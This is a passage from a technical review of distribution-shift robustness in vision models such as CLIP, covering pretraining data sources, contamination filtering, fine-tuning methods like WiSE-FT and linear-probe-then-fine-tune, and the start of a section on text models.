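The line fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts 50.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a standard network with 63.4% on ImageNet. OpenAI's model scores nearly 6 points above that prediction. It also classifies 69.2% of ImageNet-R images correctly, compared with 36.1% for the plain ResNet-50 tested by Hendrycks and colleagues, even though ResNet-50s are more accurate on ImageNet. No augmentation method in the earlier experiments produced a gain nearly this large on a natural shift.

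The two CLIP models are half a point apart in ImageNet accuracy, but the LAION model is 7 points better on sketches and 10 points worse on ImageNet-A. Different groups trained them, so the data may not be the only cause. Still, the comparison suggests that the choice of pretraining images affects robustness to each shift separately.

### Which part of CLIP causes the gain

CLIP differs from a standard ImageNet network in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes and looked for a comparison that isolates each:

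| Possible cause | What varied | What stayed the same | Effect on ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Number of pictures (earlier subsampling experiments) | Source of the pictures | None |
| Captions during training | Captions or class labels | Pictures and image network | Little or none |
| Prompts at test time | Wording and number of prompts | The trained CLIP model | None beyond that of random guessing |
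| Contrastive loss | Several contrastive methods | Pretraining on ImageNet pictures | Little or none |
| Source of the training pictures | ImageNet or Flickr pictures from another collection | Broad type of training | Large |

The comparison of captions with labels needed pictures that have both. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so the researchers traced 463,622 of them and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags. They call the result ImageNet-Captions. For 94% of the pictures, the recovered text contains the name of the ImageNet class. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 as its image network on these pairs, and trained the same image network as an ordinary classifier on the labels. Smaller sets of labelled pictures gave classifiers of lower accuracy, which makes it possible to compare the two methods at similar ID accuracy:

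| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the pictures | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all pictures | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the pictures | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text network | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
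| Labels, 60% of the pictures | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Labels, all pictures | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The models trained on captions do about as well as classifiers with similar ImageNet accuracy. They are about 2 points better on ObjectNet and slightly worse on sketches. No gain in the table is close to the tens of points that OpenAI's CLIP gains on renditions. Using the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which was already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy everywhere but left the model near the same trend.

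Fang and colleagues then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness without a language model. They used YFCC-15M, nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP gains effective robustness. They first trained a vision transformer on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered versions of the same picture. They then labelled 1.7 million pictures by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and fine-tuned the network on those. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. The two models had similar effective robustness, well above the ImageNet baseline.

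Changing the prompts sometimes raised ρ, but only by making the classifier worse. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variations, some with random words around the class name. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect, since such mixtures raise ρ automatically, as in the earlier coin-flip example. The models pretrained on ImageNet with contrastive methods had little or no ρ. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures and uses no contrastive loss, had somewhat more, though much less than CLIP. The researchers did not determine why.

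By elimination, the source of the training pictures is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. The evidence against captions is strongest, because that comparison held the pictures fixed. The evidence against dataset size is weaker, since the subsampling experiments never went beyond ImageNet, and the models trained on ImageNet-Captions were far less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP. The experiments also don't identify which property of the pictures matters. Fang and colleagues describe CLIP's data as more diverse, but they did not vary diversity by itself.

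### Mixing data from several sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Quality Not Quantity* that combining data sources did not give the most robust model, so diversity alone is not enough. They trained CLIP models with the same image network on six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned pictures: YFCC, a random part of LAION, Conceptual Captions (from unspecified web pages), RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock and Wikipedia. They varied the amount of data and the training settings to obtain a line for each source instead of a single point.

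On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave almost the same line. On the other test sets the lines differed, and the best source depended on the shift. Shutterstock was best on sketches and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the others on ImageNet-R. Carefully selected pictures from Wikipedia did not necessarily outperform barely filtered web pictures.

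Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on 7.5 million pictures from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The resulting line lay between the lines for the two sources, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pictures left the line in nearly the same place as the 15-million mixture, which extends the finding about quantity well beyond the size of ImageNet. A model trained on both sources was therefore less robust on each shift than one trained only on the better source for that shift.

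Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models had the same effect as mixing their training data. A developer can therefore estimate where the line for a proposed mixture will lie without training a model on that mixture. A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect may prefer a mixture with moderate robustness on several shifts. But for a known shift, adding pictures from a less suitable source can lower ρ even though it makes the training set larger and more varied.

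### What counts as in-distribution for a web-trained model

All these values of ρ use ImageNet accuracy as the ID accuracy, although CLIP was trained on other images. Shi and colleagues show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of ID test can reverse which models look more robust. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. With ImageNet as the ID test, the YFCC models mostly had higher ImageNetV2 accuracy than ImageNet networks with the same ID accuracy. The order mostly reversed when the ID test was held-out YFCC images. Each group looked robust when the ID test came from the other group's training source, because low accuracy on an unfamiliar ID test lowers the expected OOD accuracy.

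Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID tests at once. If x is a model's accuracy on the first test and y its accuracy on the second, then

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

The weights w_x and w_y and the constant b come from a least-squares fit to many models. On a three-dimensional graph with logit scales, the baseline is a plane instead of a line. The researchers used models trained on each source and on mixtures of the two, so that the fit would cover many combinations of the two ID accuracies.

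An invented example shows what the second test does. Model I learned from ImageNet and model W from web pictures, and both score 50% under the shift:

| Model | ImageNet test | Web test | OOD | ρ, ImageNet test only | ρ, web test only | ρ, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 80% | 60% | 50% | 0 | +22.7 | 0 |
| W | 60% | 80% | 50% | +22.7 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the baseline for ImageNet networks divides the odds of a correct answer by 4. At 80% accuracy, the odds fall from 4 to 1, which gives a predicted accuracy of 50%, so model I lies on the line. At 60%, they fall from 1.5 to 0.375, which gives 27.3%, so model W beats its prediction by 22.7 points. If web-trained models follow the same rule on the web test, the result is reversed. Now let the plane have w_x = w_y = 0.5 and b = −0.896. Since logit(80%) is 1.386 and logit(60%) is 0.405, both models get a predicted logit of 0.5 ×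 1.386 + 0.5 × 0.405 − 0.896, which is almost 0, or 50% accuracy. Neither has any effective robustness. A third model with 60% on both ID tests would have a predicted accuracy of 38.0%. If it also scored 50% under the shift, its ρ would be +12.0, so the new measure isn't zero for every model.

The researchers made ID test sets for YFCC and LAION by matching captions with ImageNet class names and holding out 50 pictures for each class with enough matches. The next table gives the average results for 14 CLIP models trained on up to 15 million LAION pictures. The R² columns show the fit across all 107 models in this comparison, including those trained on ImageNet or on mixtures.

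| Shifted test set | ρ, one ID test | ρ, two ID tests | R², one ID test | R², two ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.4 | 0.0 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.7 | −1.1 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

Averaged over the four sets, ρ fell from 6.0 points to zero for the LAION models and from 2.6 to 0.8 for models trained on YFCC. The values with one ID test are not comparable with those of Taori and colleagues, because here the single line was also fitted to the web-trained models.

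A plane has one more adjustable number than a line, so some improvement in fit is guaranteed. A better check is to test the plane on models that were not used to fit it. Shi and colleagues did this with CLIP models that others had trained on all of LAION-400M. With the plane in place of the line, the models' ρ fell from +38.9 points to −1.3 on sketches and from +39.8 to +7.5 on renditions. Most of the apparent gain disappeared here too, although the remaining gain on renditions is larger than most in the Taori testbed.

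Fang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues therefore agree on the main observation, that the training source largely determines OOD accuracy at a given ImageNet accuracy. They disagree about whether to call this robustness. The LAION test comes from a collection that includes drawings and paintings, so accuracy on it probably reflects some skill at recognising renditions, which the plane then counts as ordinary ID performance. This is right for someone who wants to know whether CLIP learns more robustly from its data than other models do from theirs. It is little use to a developer who needs a classifier for sketches, since CLIP's higher accuracy on them is the same under either measure.

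The measure requires knowledge of the training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it properly to the original CLIP. Shi and colleagues also assume that the two ID test sets resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted set, and they acknowledge that web-trained models may already have seen pictures like those in the "shifted" sets.

### Removing pictures that resemble the test

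Researchers can test that last possibility by removing pictures from LAION and training CLIP again. Mayilvahanan and colleagues first measured how closely LAION resembles the test sets, using the cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings of the pictures. They found that 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A LAION-trained CLIP classified 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates correctly, but only 35% of the sketches without a similar training picture.

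Their filter makes LAION no closer to a test set than ImageNet is:

1. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity.
2. Delete every LAION picture that is more similar to the test picture than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

They started from LAION-200M, a version without most internal duplicates, and added ImageNet's training pictures with simple captions. Halving LAION in this way had cost less than a point on ImageNet and on sketches, another sign that quantity matters little. The table gives zero-shot accuracy before and after filtering:

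| Pictures removed | Number | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 59.7 | 44.0 |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 59.5 | 44.1 |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 58.6 | 44.4 |

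Removing close copies of ImageNet-Sketch images from CLIP's pretraining data lowered its accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14% on sketches, and CLIP trained on the filtered data still scores about 31 points above that. The close copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues attribute the rest to the scale and diversity of the data, but the experiment didn't test either.

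The filter left most drawings and paintings in the training set. If the test set contains a sketch of a dog, the filter removes very similar sketches of dogs but may keep sketches of cats and sketches of dogs in another style or pose. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by several of the same researchers, calls this remaining overlap domain contamination, as opposed to sample contamination, in which the training set contains near-copies of test pictures.

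To remove all renditions, they needed a program that could recognise them. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures and 12,000 test-set pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Pictures counted as natural if they kept fine texture and as renditions if their texture was flat or simplified. They trained classifiers on the LAION labels and set strict thresholds, so that about 98% of the validation pictures assigned to a domain belonged to it. At these thresholds, at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, or about 16 million pictures, are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. The earlier set, filtered for all six tests, still contained about 12 million renditions.

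CLIP trained on LAION-Natural, the 57 million pictures that a classifier accepted as natural, did significantly worse on renditions. The researchers conclude that examples from the test domain explain a significant part of CLIP's original performance, and that web-scale training gives only an illusion of OOD generalisation. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the loss of effective robustness, because the amount of data had little effect on ρ in the other experiments. On a held-out sample, 5% of the pictures that the classifier accepted as natural were not, so even this model may have seen some renditions in training, which would inflate its performance on them.

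The two filtering experiments are compatible because they test different explanations. The 2023 experiment rules out that CLIP mostly recognises sketches it has nearly seen before, while the 2024 experiment shows that CLIP still depends on having seen sketches of some kind. A model that can recognise new drawings after training on millions of others may still fail on drawings if it is trained only on photographs. This also fits the Gaussian model, in which training data that carry information about a particular shift raise a classifier above the line for that shift.

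This explanation applies mainly to renditions and sketches. Filtering barely changed accuracy on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, and a division into natural pictures and renditions can't explain gains on sets of ordinary photographs. Those gains are smaller, and on ImageNetV2 nearly all of them disappear under the second ID test.

### Are the older test sets still out-of-distribution?

Simulated corruptions raise the same problem. The corruptions in ImageNet-C were unfamiliar to networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of these corruptions and easily found pictures that look like those in ImageNet-C. They argue that high scores on ImageNet-C no longer show whether web-trained models can handle unfamiliar pictures.

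Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One turns the picture into a mosaic of other pictures, and another redraws it with bent vertical lines. The other four shift strips and colours sideways, cover the object with geometric shapes, cover it with patches of other pictures, and brighten and darken alternate squares. Each distortion has five levels of strength. There are 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the same test.

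There is reasonable but indirect evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. A standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, based on a network's internal features, gave about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues also point to lower accuracy on LAION-C, which is weaker evidence because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. They set the highest distortion strengths so that either people or a vision transformer would do no better than chance, and the pasted patches hide between 66% and 92% of the object. The pictures still contain enough information to classify, since fine-tuning one large network on the same distortions raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines.

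A selection of their results follows. The CLIP networks here had further training on ImageNet, which tends to reduce CLIP's robustness advantage.

| Network or observer | Pretraining | ImageNet (%) | LAION-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 30 million pictures from several datasets | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| ViT-H | CLIP, LAION | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ViT-L | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CLIP, LAION | 87.6 | 42.3 |
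| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | ImageNet-21K | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches | CLIP, LAION | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | None | 82.3 | 33.2 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| Best of 19 people | – | – | 55.2 |
| Average of 19 people | – | – | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues see the best networks' scores as a sign of real progress with unexpected pictures, since those networks beat even the best human observer. They add that the networks make different mistakes from people and probably use background details still visible around a covered object.

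Their results also allow a rough test of whether web pretraining helps beyond ID accuracy. Sixteen networks in the full results have an ImageNet score, and a straight line fitted to them on the logit scale has an r² of 0.94. The five CLIP networks lie between 8.9 points below this line and 3.0 points above it, averaging 2.2 points below. So on distortions that are rare in web data, pretraining on captioned web pictures gives these networks no visible advantage over others of equal ImageNet accuracy. This fits the results of the filtering experiments, as web pretraining raises ρ most on the kinds of pictures that the web already contains. However, the calculation doesn't cover zero-shot CLIP, and it compares accuracy on 1,000 classes with accuracy on 16.

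## What fine-tuning does to a pretrained model's robustness

CLIP has the most effective robustness in zero-shot use. A developer with labelled pictures for a task will usually fine-tune the model on them, since this raises accuracy on that task. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, list OpenAI's results for a large CLIP model before and after its last layer was fitted to ImageNet:

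| Test set | Zero-shot (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | −4.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 66.2 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | −1.9 |

ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, while accuracy fell on four of the five shifted sets. ImageNetV2 looks like the exception, but the model lost effective robustness (ρ) there too. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted this baseline to standard ImageNet models:

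logit(β) = 0.9225 · logit(acc_ID) − 0.4896

Based on the model's ImageNet accuracy, the baseline predicts 64.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2 before fine-tuning and 75.8% after, a gain of 11.6 points. The model gained only 5.8 points, so its ρ, the difference between actual and predicted accuracy, fell from +5.9 points to +0.1.

Pretraining had thus made this model more robust than its ImageNet accuracy indicated, and further training removed much of that robustness while raising ImageNet accuracy. Some of the drop in ρ may come from the choice of baseline, because ImageNet is not truly in-distribution for a zero-shot model. But accuracy also fell on renditions, sketches and ObjectNet, and those drops do not depend on any baseline.

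### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues tested networks after every epoch of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1. They also fine-tuned BiT networks pretrained on Google's JFT images on ImageNet, and tested them on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. For comparison, they trained the same architectures from random weights.

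The pretrained networks began near the baseline, rose above it, and then fell back towards it. At their peak they matched the ρ of zero-shot CLIP, which is about 6 points on ImageNetV2 by the fit above. By convergence, ρ had almost disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. The randomly initialised networks had no significant ρ at any stage. As the pretrained networks' ρ fell, their ID and OOD accuracy both rose, but OOD accuracy rose less than expected from the gain in ID accuracy.

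A BiT network that had returned to the line on ImageNetV2 still had positive ρ on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always remove all the robustness gained from pretraining.

The peak itself is partly an artefact of how ρ is defined. Consider an imaginary classifier that loses nothing between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. Its ρ is the whole distance between equal accuracy and the baseline, and the fitted numbers give the following values:

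| Accuracy on both sets (%) | Baseline for CIFAR-10.1 (%) | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 38.4 | 11.6 |
| 70 | 55.8 | 14.2 |
| 90 | 79.5 | 10.5 |
| 98 | 94.1 | 3.9 |

Even this perfectly robust classifier would appear to gain and then lose robustness as it became more accurate. Andreassen and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each network's ρ by the ρ that the perfectly robust classifier would have at the same ID accuracy. For the BiT networks, this ratio mostly declined throughout fine-tuning. The networks apparently start with robustness from pretraining and lose it gradually.

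### What makes the peak higher

With more pretraining data from random fractions of JFT, the highest ρ on CIFAR-10.1 during fine-tuning rose until the networks had 32 million pictures, then levelled off. Andreassen and colleagues suspect that it stopped rising because every network had the same number of pretraining steps. Nguyen and colleagues found that doubling the data hardly moved the line for CLIP models, but that line was fitted through finished zero-shot models, whereas Andreassen and colleagues measured the highest point of a curve during fine-tuning.

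Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K generally peaked higher than those pretrained on ImageNet, and JFT networks peaked higher still. Andreassen and colleagues credit both dataset size and diversity, but the three datasets differ in both, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Adding a round of training on ImageNet between ImageNet-21K and CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point.

Larger networks usually peaked higher too, which partly supports the claim that size adds robustness. But the smallest BiT network pretrained on ImageNet peaked higher than its larger versions and than networks of the same size pretrained on more data. On ImageNetV2, any robustness that size added had also mostly disappeared by convergence.

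The choice of fine-tuning images also affects robustness. Networks fine-tuned on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images had higher effective robustness (ρ) than those fine-tuned on 5,000 easy or random ones, but lower final accuracy. Hard CIFAR-10 images may simply be more like those in CIFAR-10.1.

None of the attempts to keep ρ high at high accuracy worked. One attempt mixed ImageNet images back into the fine-tuning data to keep a ResNet-18 from forgetting them. Its ImageNet accuracy then fell only from 69% to 63%, rather than to 39%, but its ρ on CIFAR-10.1 was no higher. Forgetting the pretraining task is therefore not enough to explain the loss of ρ. Penalising changes to the pretrained last layer and phasing out easy images didn't help either.

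### Pictures that no other model gets right

Mania and Sra had shown that accuracies fall near a line when models make similar mistakes and the shift is limited, and they guessed that CLIP's mistakes were different. Andreassen and colleagues confirmed this. Compared with standard models, zero-shot CLIP and a BiT network at its peak were right more often on pictures that a more accurate model got wrong, and wrong more often on pictures that a less accurate model got right. The limit on the shift still held for 99.8% of the patterns they checked, so the condition that failed was the similarity of the models' mistakes.

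Every model in the testbed misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures. The BiT network at its peak got 237 of these right, about 10%, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The 237 pictures came from 198 classes, and the researchers found no pattern among them. They make up only about half a percent of the test set. The result suggests that BiT makes different errors from the testbed models, but it doesn't measure robustness to distribution shift, because these are ordinary ImageNet pictures.

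Making different mistakes from standard models doesn't guarantee robustness either. After fine-tuning, CLIP had almost no effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2, even though its mistakes still differed more from those of standard models than the fine-tuned BiT network's did.

### When pretrained models stay on the line

Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on three tasks, and compared them with networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, the pretrained networks had higher ID and OOD accuracy, but they followed the same linear trend between the two as the networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife images, they followed a different trend.

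The researchers conjecture that viewpoint explains the difference. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, whereas the wildlife training set covers a limited range of camera positions, so pretraining could help a network recognise animals from a new camera's angle. Satellites always photograph from above, so pretraining on other angles would bring little benefit. The researchers did not test this conjecture in that study.

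On the wildlife task, fine-tuned networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tended to lie above the line for those trained without it. But the networks with the best ID and OOD scores used no weight decay, so again lying above the line did not identify the most useful model.

Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without training them on CIFAR-10, restricting their answers to ImageNet classes that match the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These zero-shot networks formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the two test sets, but were still less accurate on CIFAR-10.2. Part of the usual drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from fitting CIFAR-10's training images, and part from CIFAR-10.2 being harder for current methods.

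Networks trained from scratch on ImageNet pictures of the ten classes fell in between. They were more accurate than the zero-shot networks and closer to the original line. Zero-shot CLIP was only slightly above that line. CLIP with a newly trained last layer stayed above the line on CIFAR-10 but not on the satellite pictures, perhaps because few web pictures show the ground from space.

### Training the last layer first

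A classifier's last layer, or head, turns the network's features into class scores. Full fine-tuning usually starts the head from random weights and trains every layer at once. Linear probing trains only the head and leaves the features fixed. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue that full fine-tuning damages good features because it changes them unevenly.

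In a small example, the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by the head, v. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so fine-tuning only has to set v to 2. However, x₂ is always 0 in the fine-tuning data.

- Linear probing learns v = 2 and is right on every input.
- Full fine-tuning from v = 0 raises v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps it ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Because x₂ was always 0, b₂ is still 1. The network is right on all the training data, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it gives 1.25 instead of 2.
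- Full fine-tuning from v = 2 changes nothing, since there is no error to correct.

Real features are imperfect, so linear probing usually fits the task less well than full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues therefore combine the two:

1. Freeze the pretrained layers and train the head.
2. Starting from that head, train the whole network.

They compared the methods on six in-distribution datasets and ten distribution shifts. For ImageNet, the methods start from a CLIP vision transformer, and the last column gives the average across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The bottom figure in that column is derived from their overall average.

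| Method | ID average (%) | OOD average (%) | ImageNet (%) | Four ImageNet shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 81.7 | 48.1 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 58.1 |
| Last layer first | 85.7 | 68.9 | 81.7 | 60.6 |

Full fine-tuning and the two-step method started from the same pretrained network and reached the same ImageNet accuracy, but their accuracy under shift differed by more than 12 points. This comparison requires no baseline and is direct evidence that ID accuracy does not determine OOD accuracy. The ImageNet figures come from single training runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

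Linear probing's advantage over full fine-tuning depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on CIFAR-10.1 (92.3% against 82.7%) and on ImageNetV2. With a weaker pretrained network, it was also more accurate on a shift between kinds of animal (71% against 66%).

The theory also predicts that stopping early can't fix full fine-tuning. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%. They also measured how far features moved on the animal dataset. Full fine-tuning moved them by 0.0188 on ID pictures and 0.0167 on OOD pictures, while the two-step method moved them about 20 times less. As predicted, the OOD features moved less than the ID ones, but they still moved nearly 90% as far, whereas in the small example the unused part of the feature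 doesn't move at all.

Distorted features cannot be the only cause of lost robustness, because fitting only the head to one dataset can evidently reduce it too. In the CLIP results at the start of this section, accuracy on renditions fell even though the features never changed. Andreassen and colleagues likewise found that ρ rose and fell in much the same way whether they trained the whole network or only the last layer.

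### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues keep the zero-shot model and combine it with the fine-tuned one:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model in the usual way, and keep a copy of its original weights.
2. Average each original weight with the fine-tuned weight in the same position.

w = (1 − a) · w_zero + a · w_fine

WiSE-FT averages each weight of the zero-shot model with the same weight of the fine-tuned model, where a is the fine-tuned model's share of the average. Setting a to 0 gives the zero-shot model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, a = 0.5 makes it 0.4. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the fine-tuned model. "Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" recommends a = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift.

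If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. This helps when the models make different mistakes, as zero-shot and fine-tuned models tend to. The equivalence doesn't hold when the whole network changes, and averaging the weights of two unrelated networks typically gives a network no better than an untrained one. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stays high all along the straight path between the two sets of weights, though why this happens is still an open question.

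On the five ImageNet shifts in the first table, WiSE-FT was 4 to 6 points more accurate than earlier methods, and its ImageNet accuracy was 1.6 points higher. With a = 0.5, it also improved on ordinary fine-tuning on six other shifts:

| Shifted test set | Gain over ordinary fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | 3.5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 2.1 |
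| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | 23.2 |

ID accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points in these tests. Wortsman and colleagues also found that small changes to the fine-tuning settings could change OOD accuracy substantially, and that ID accuracy alone was not enough to identify the best settings. A developer who tunes a pretrained model on ID accuracy can therefore choose a less robust version without noticing.

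*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same averaging to language models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The averaging is meant to combine the varied answers of early checkpoints with the accuracy of later ones, so the paper doesn't test robustness to distribution shift in the same sense.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons are less favourable to these remedies. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet with several methods:

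| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 56.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2 | 58.1 |
| FLYP | 72.2 | 55.3 |
| TPGM | 74.1 | 57.6 |
| SPD | 73.7 | 57.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning again raised ImageNet accuracy, by 11.5 points, and slightly lowered accuracy under shift. WiSE-FT had the highest accuracy under shift, where it gained 1.5 points, but it lost 4.7 points on ImageNet. TPGM and SPD, two other methods meant to preserve robustness, each gained about a point under shift and lost much less on ImageNet. WiSE-FT's trade-off depends on a, so one row can't show its best possible result.

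FLYP fine-tunes CLIP with the contrastive loss used in its pretraining. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which adapts the idea to adversarial training, reports that earlier work found FLYP better than ordinary fine-tuning with a classification loss. In the table, FLYP is worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures, so its benefit seems to depend on the model or the training settings.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) contradicts the ranking that Kumar and colleagues found. Across six kinds of picture, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings, linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness of seven strategies (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). When Kumar and colleagues trained on sketches and tested on other kinds of picture, linear probing beat full fine-tuning by 24 points. Weaker pretrained features could explain the reversal, but so could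 differences in the models and training settings. Freezing the features may therefore not always protect robustness.

Fine-tuning for one kind of robustness can also damage another. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, four earlier methods that fine-tune CLIP to resist adversarial pixel changes averaged 38% to 43% under ordinary shifts, far below the zero-shot model. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on classification, segmentation and question answering with natural but difficult pictures. It found that "robust CLIP", a version fine-tuned against adversarial attacks, did worse than the original CLIP in most cases.

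## Evidence from language tasks

Language models usually get general pretraining before they learn a particular task, so the same dispute arises for text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) created natural shifts from seven text datasets. The tasks included judging reviews, answering questions about news articles and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on one source and tested it on that source and on related ones.

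### Pretrained transformers and older models

Most of the older models in the study represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, called a word vector. They combine the vectors with a simple average, a convolutional network or an LSTM, which reads the words in order. The newer models are pretrained transformers, including BERT (base and large) and RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on more data.

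The table shows how accurately some of the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. IMDb contains full-length reviews by the public, and SST-2 contains short reviews by experts. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Trained on IMDb: IMDb (%) | SST-2 (%) | Gap | Trained on SST-2: SST-2 (%) | IMDb (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, word2vec vectors | 89.9 | 63.7 | 26.3 | 87.5 | 78.0 | 9.5 |
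| Convolutional, word2vec vectors | 91.0 | 83.0 | 8.0 | 85.3 | 81.0 | 4.4 |
| LSTM, GloVe vectors | 91.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 | 87.4 | 82.1 | 5.3 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.3 | 91.9 | 87.5 | 4.4 |
| BERT Large | 92.9 | 88.6 | 4.3 | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
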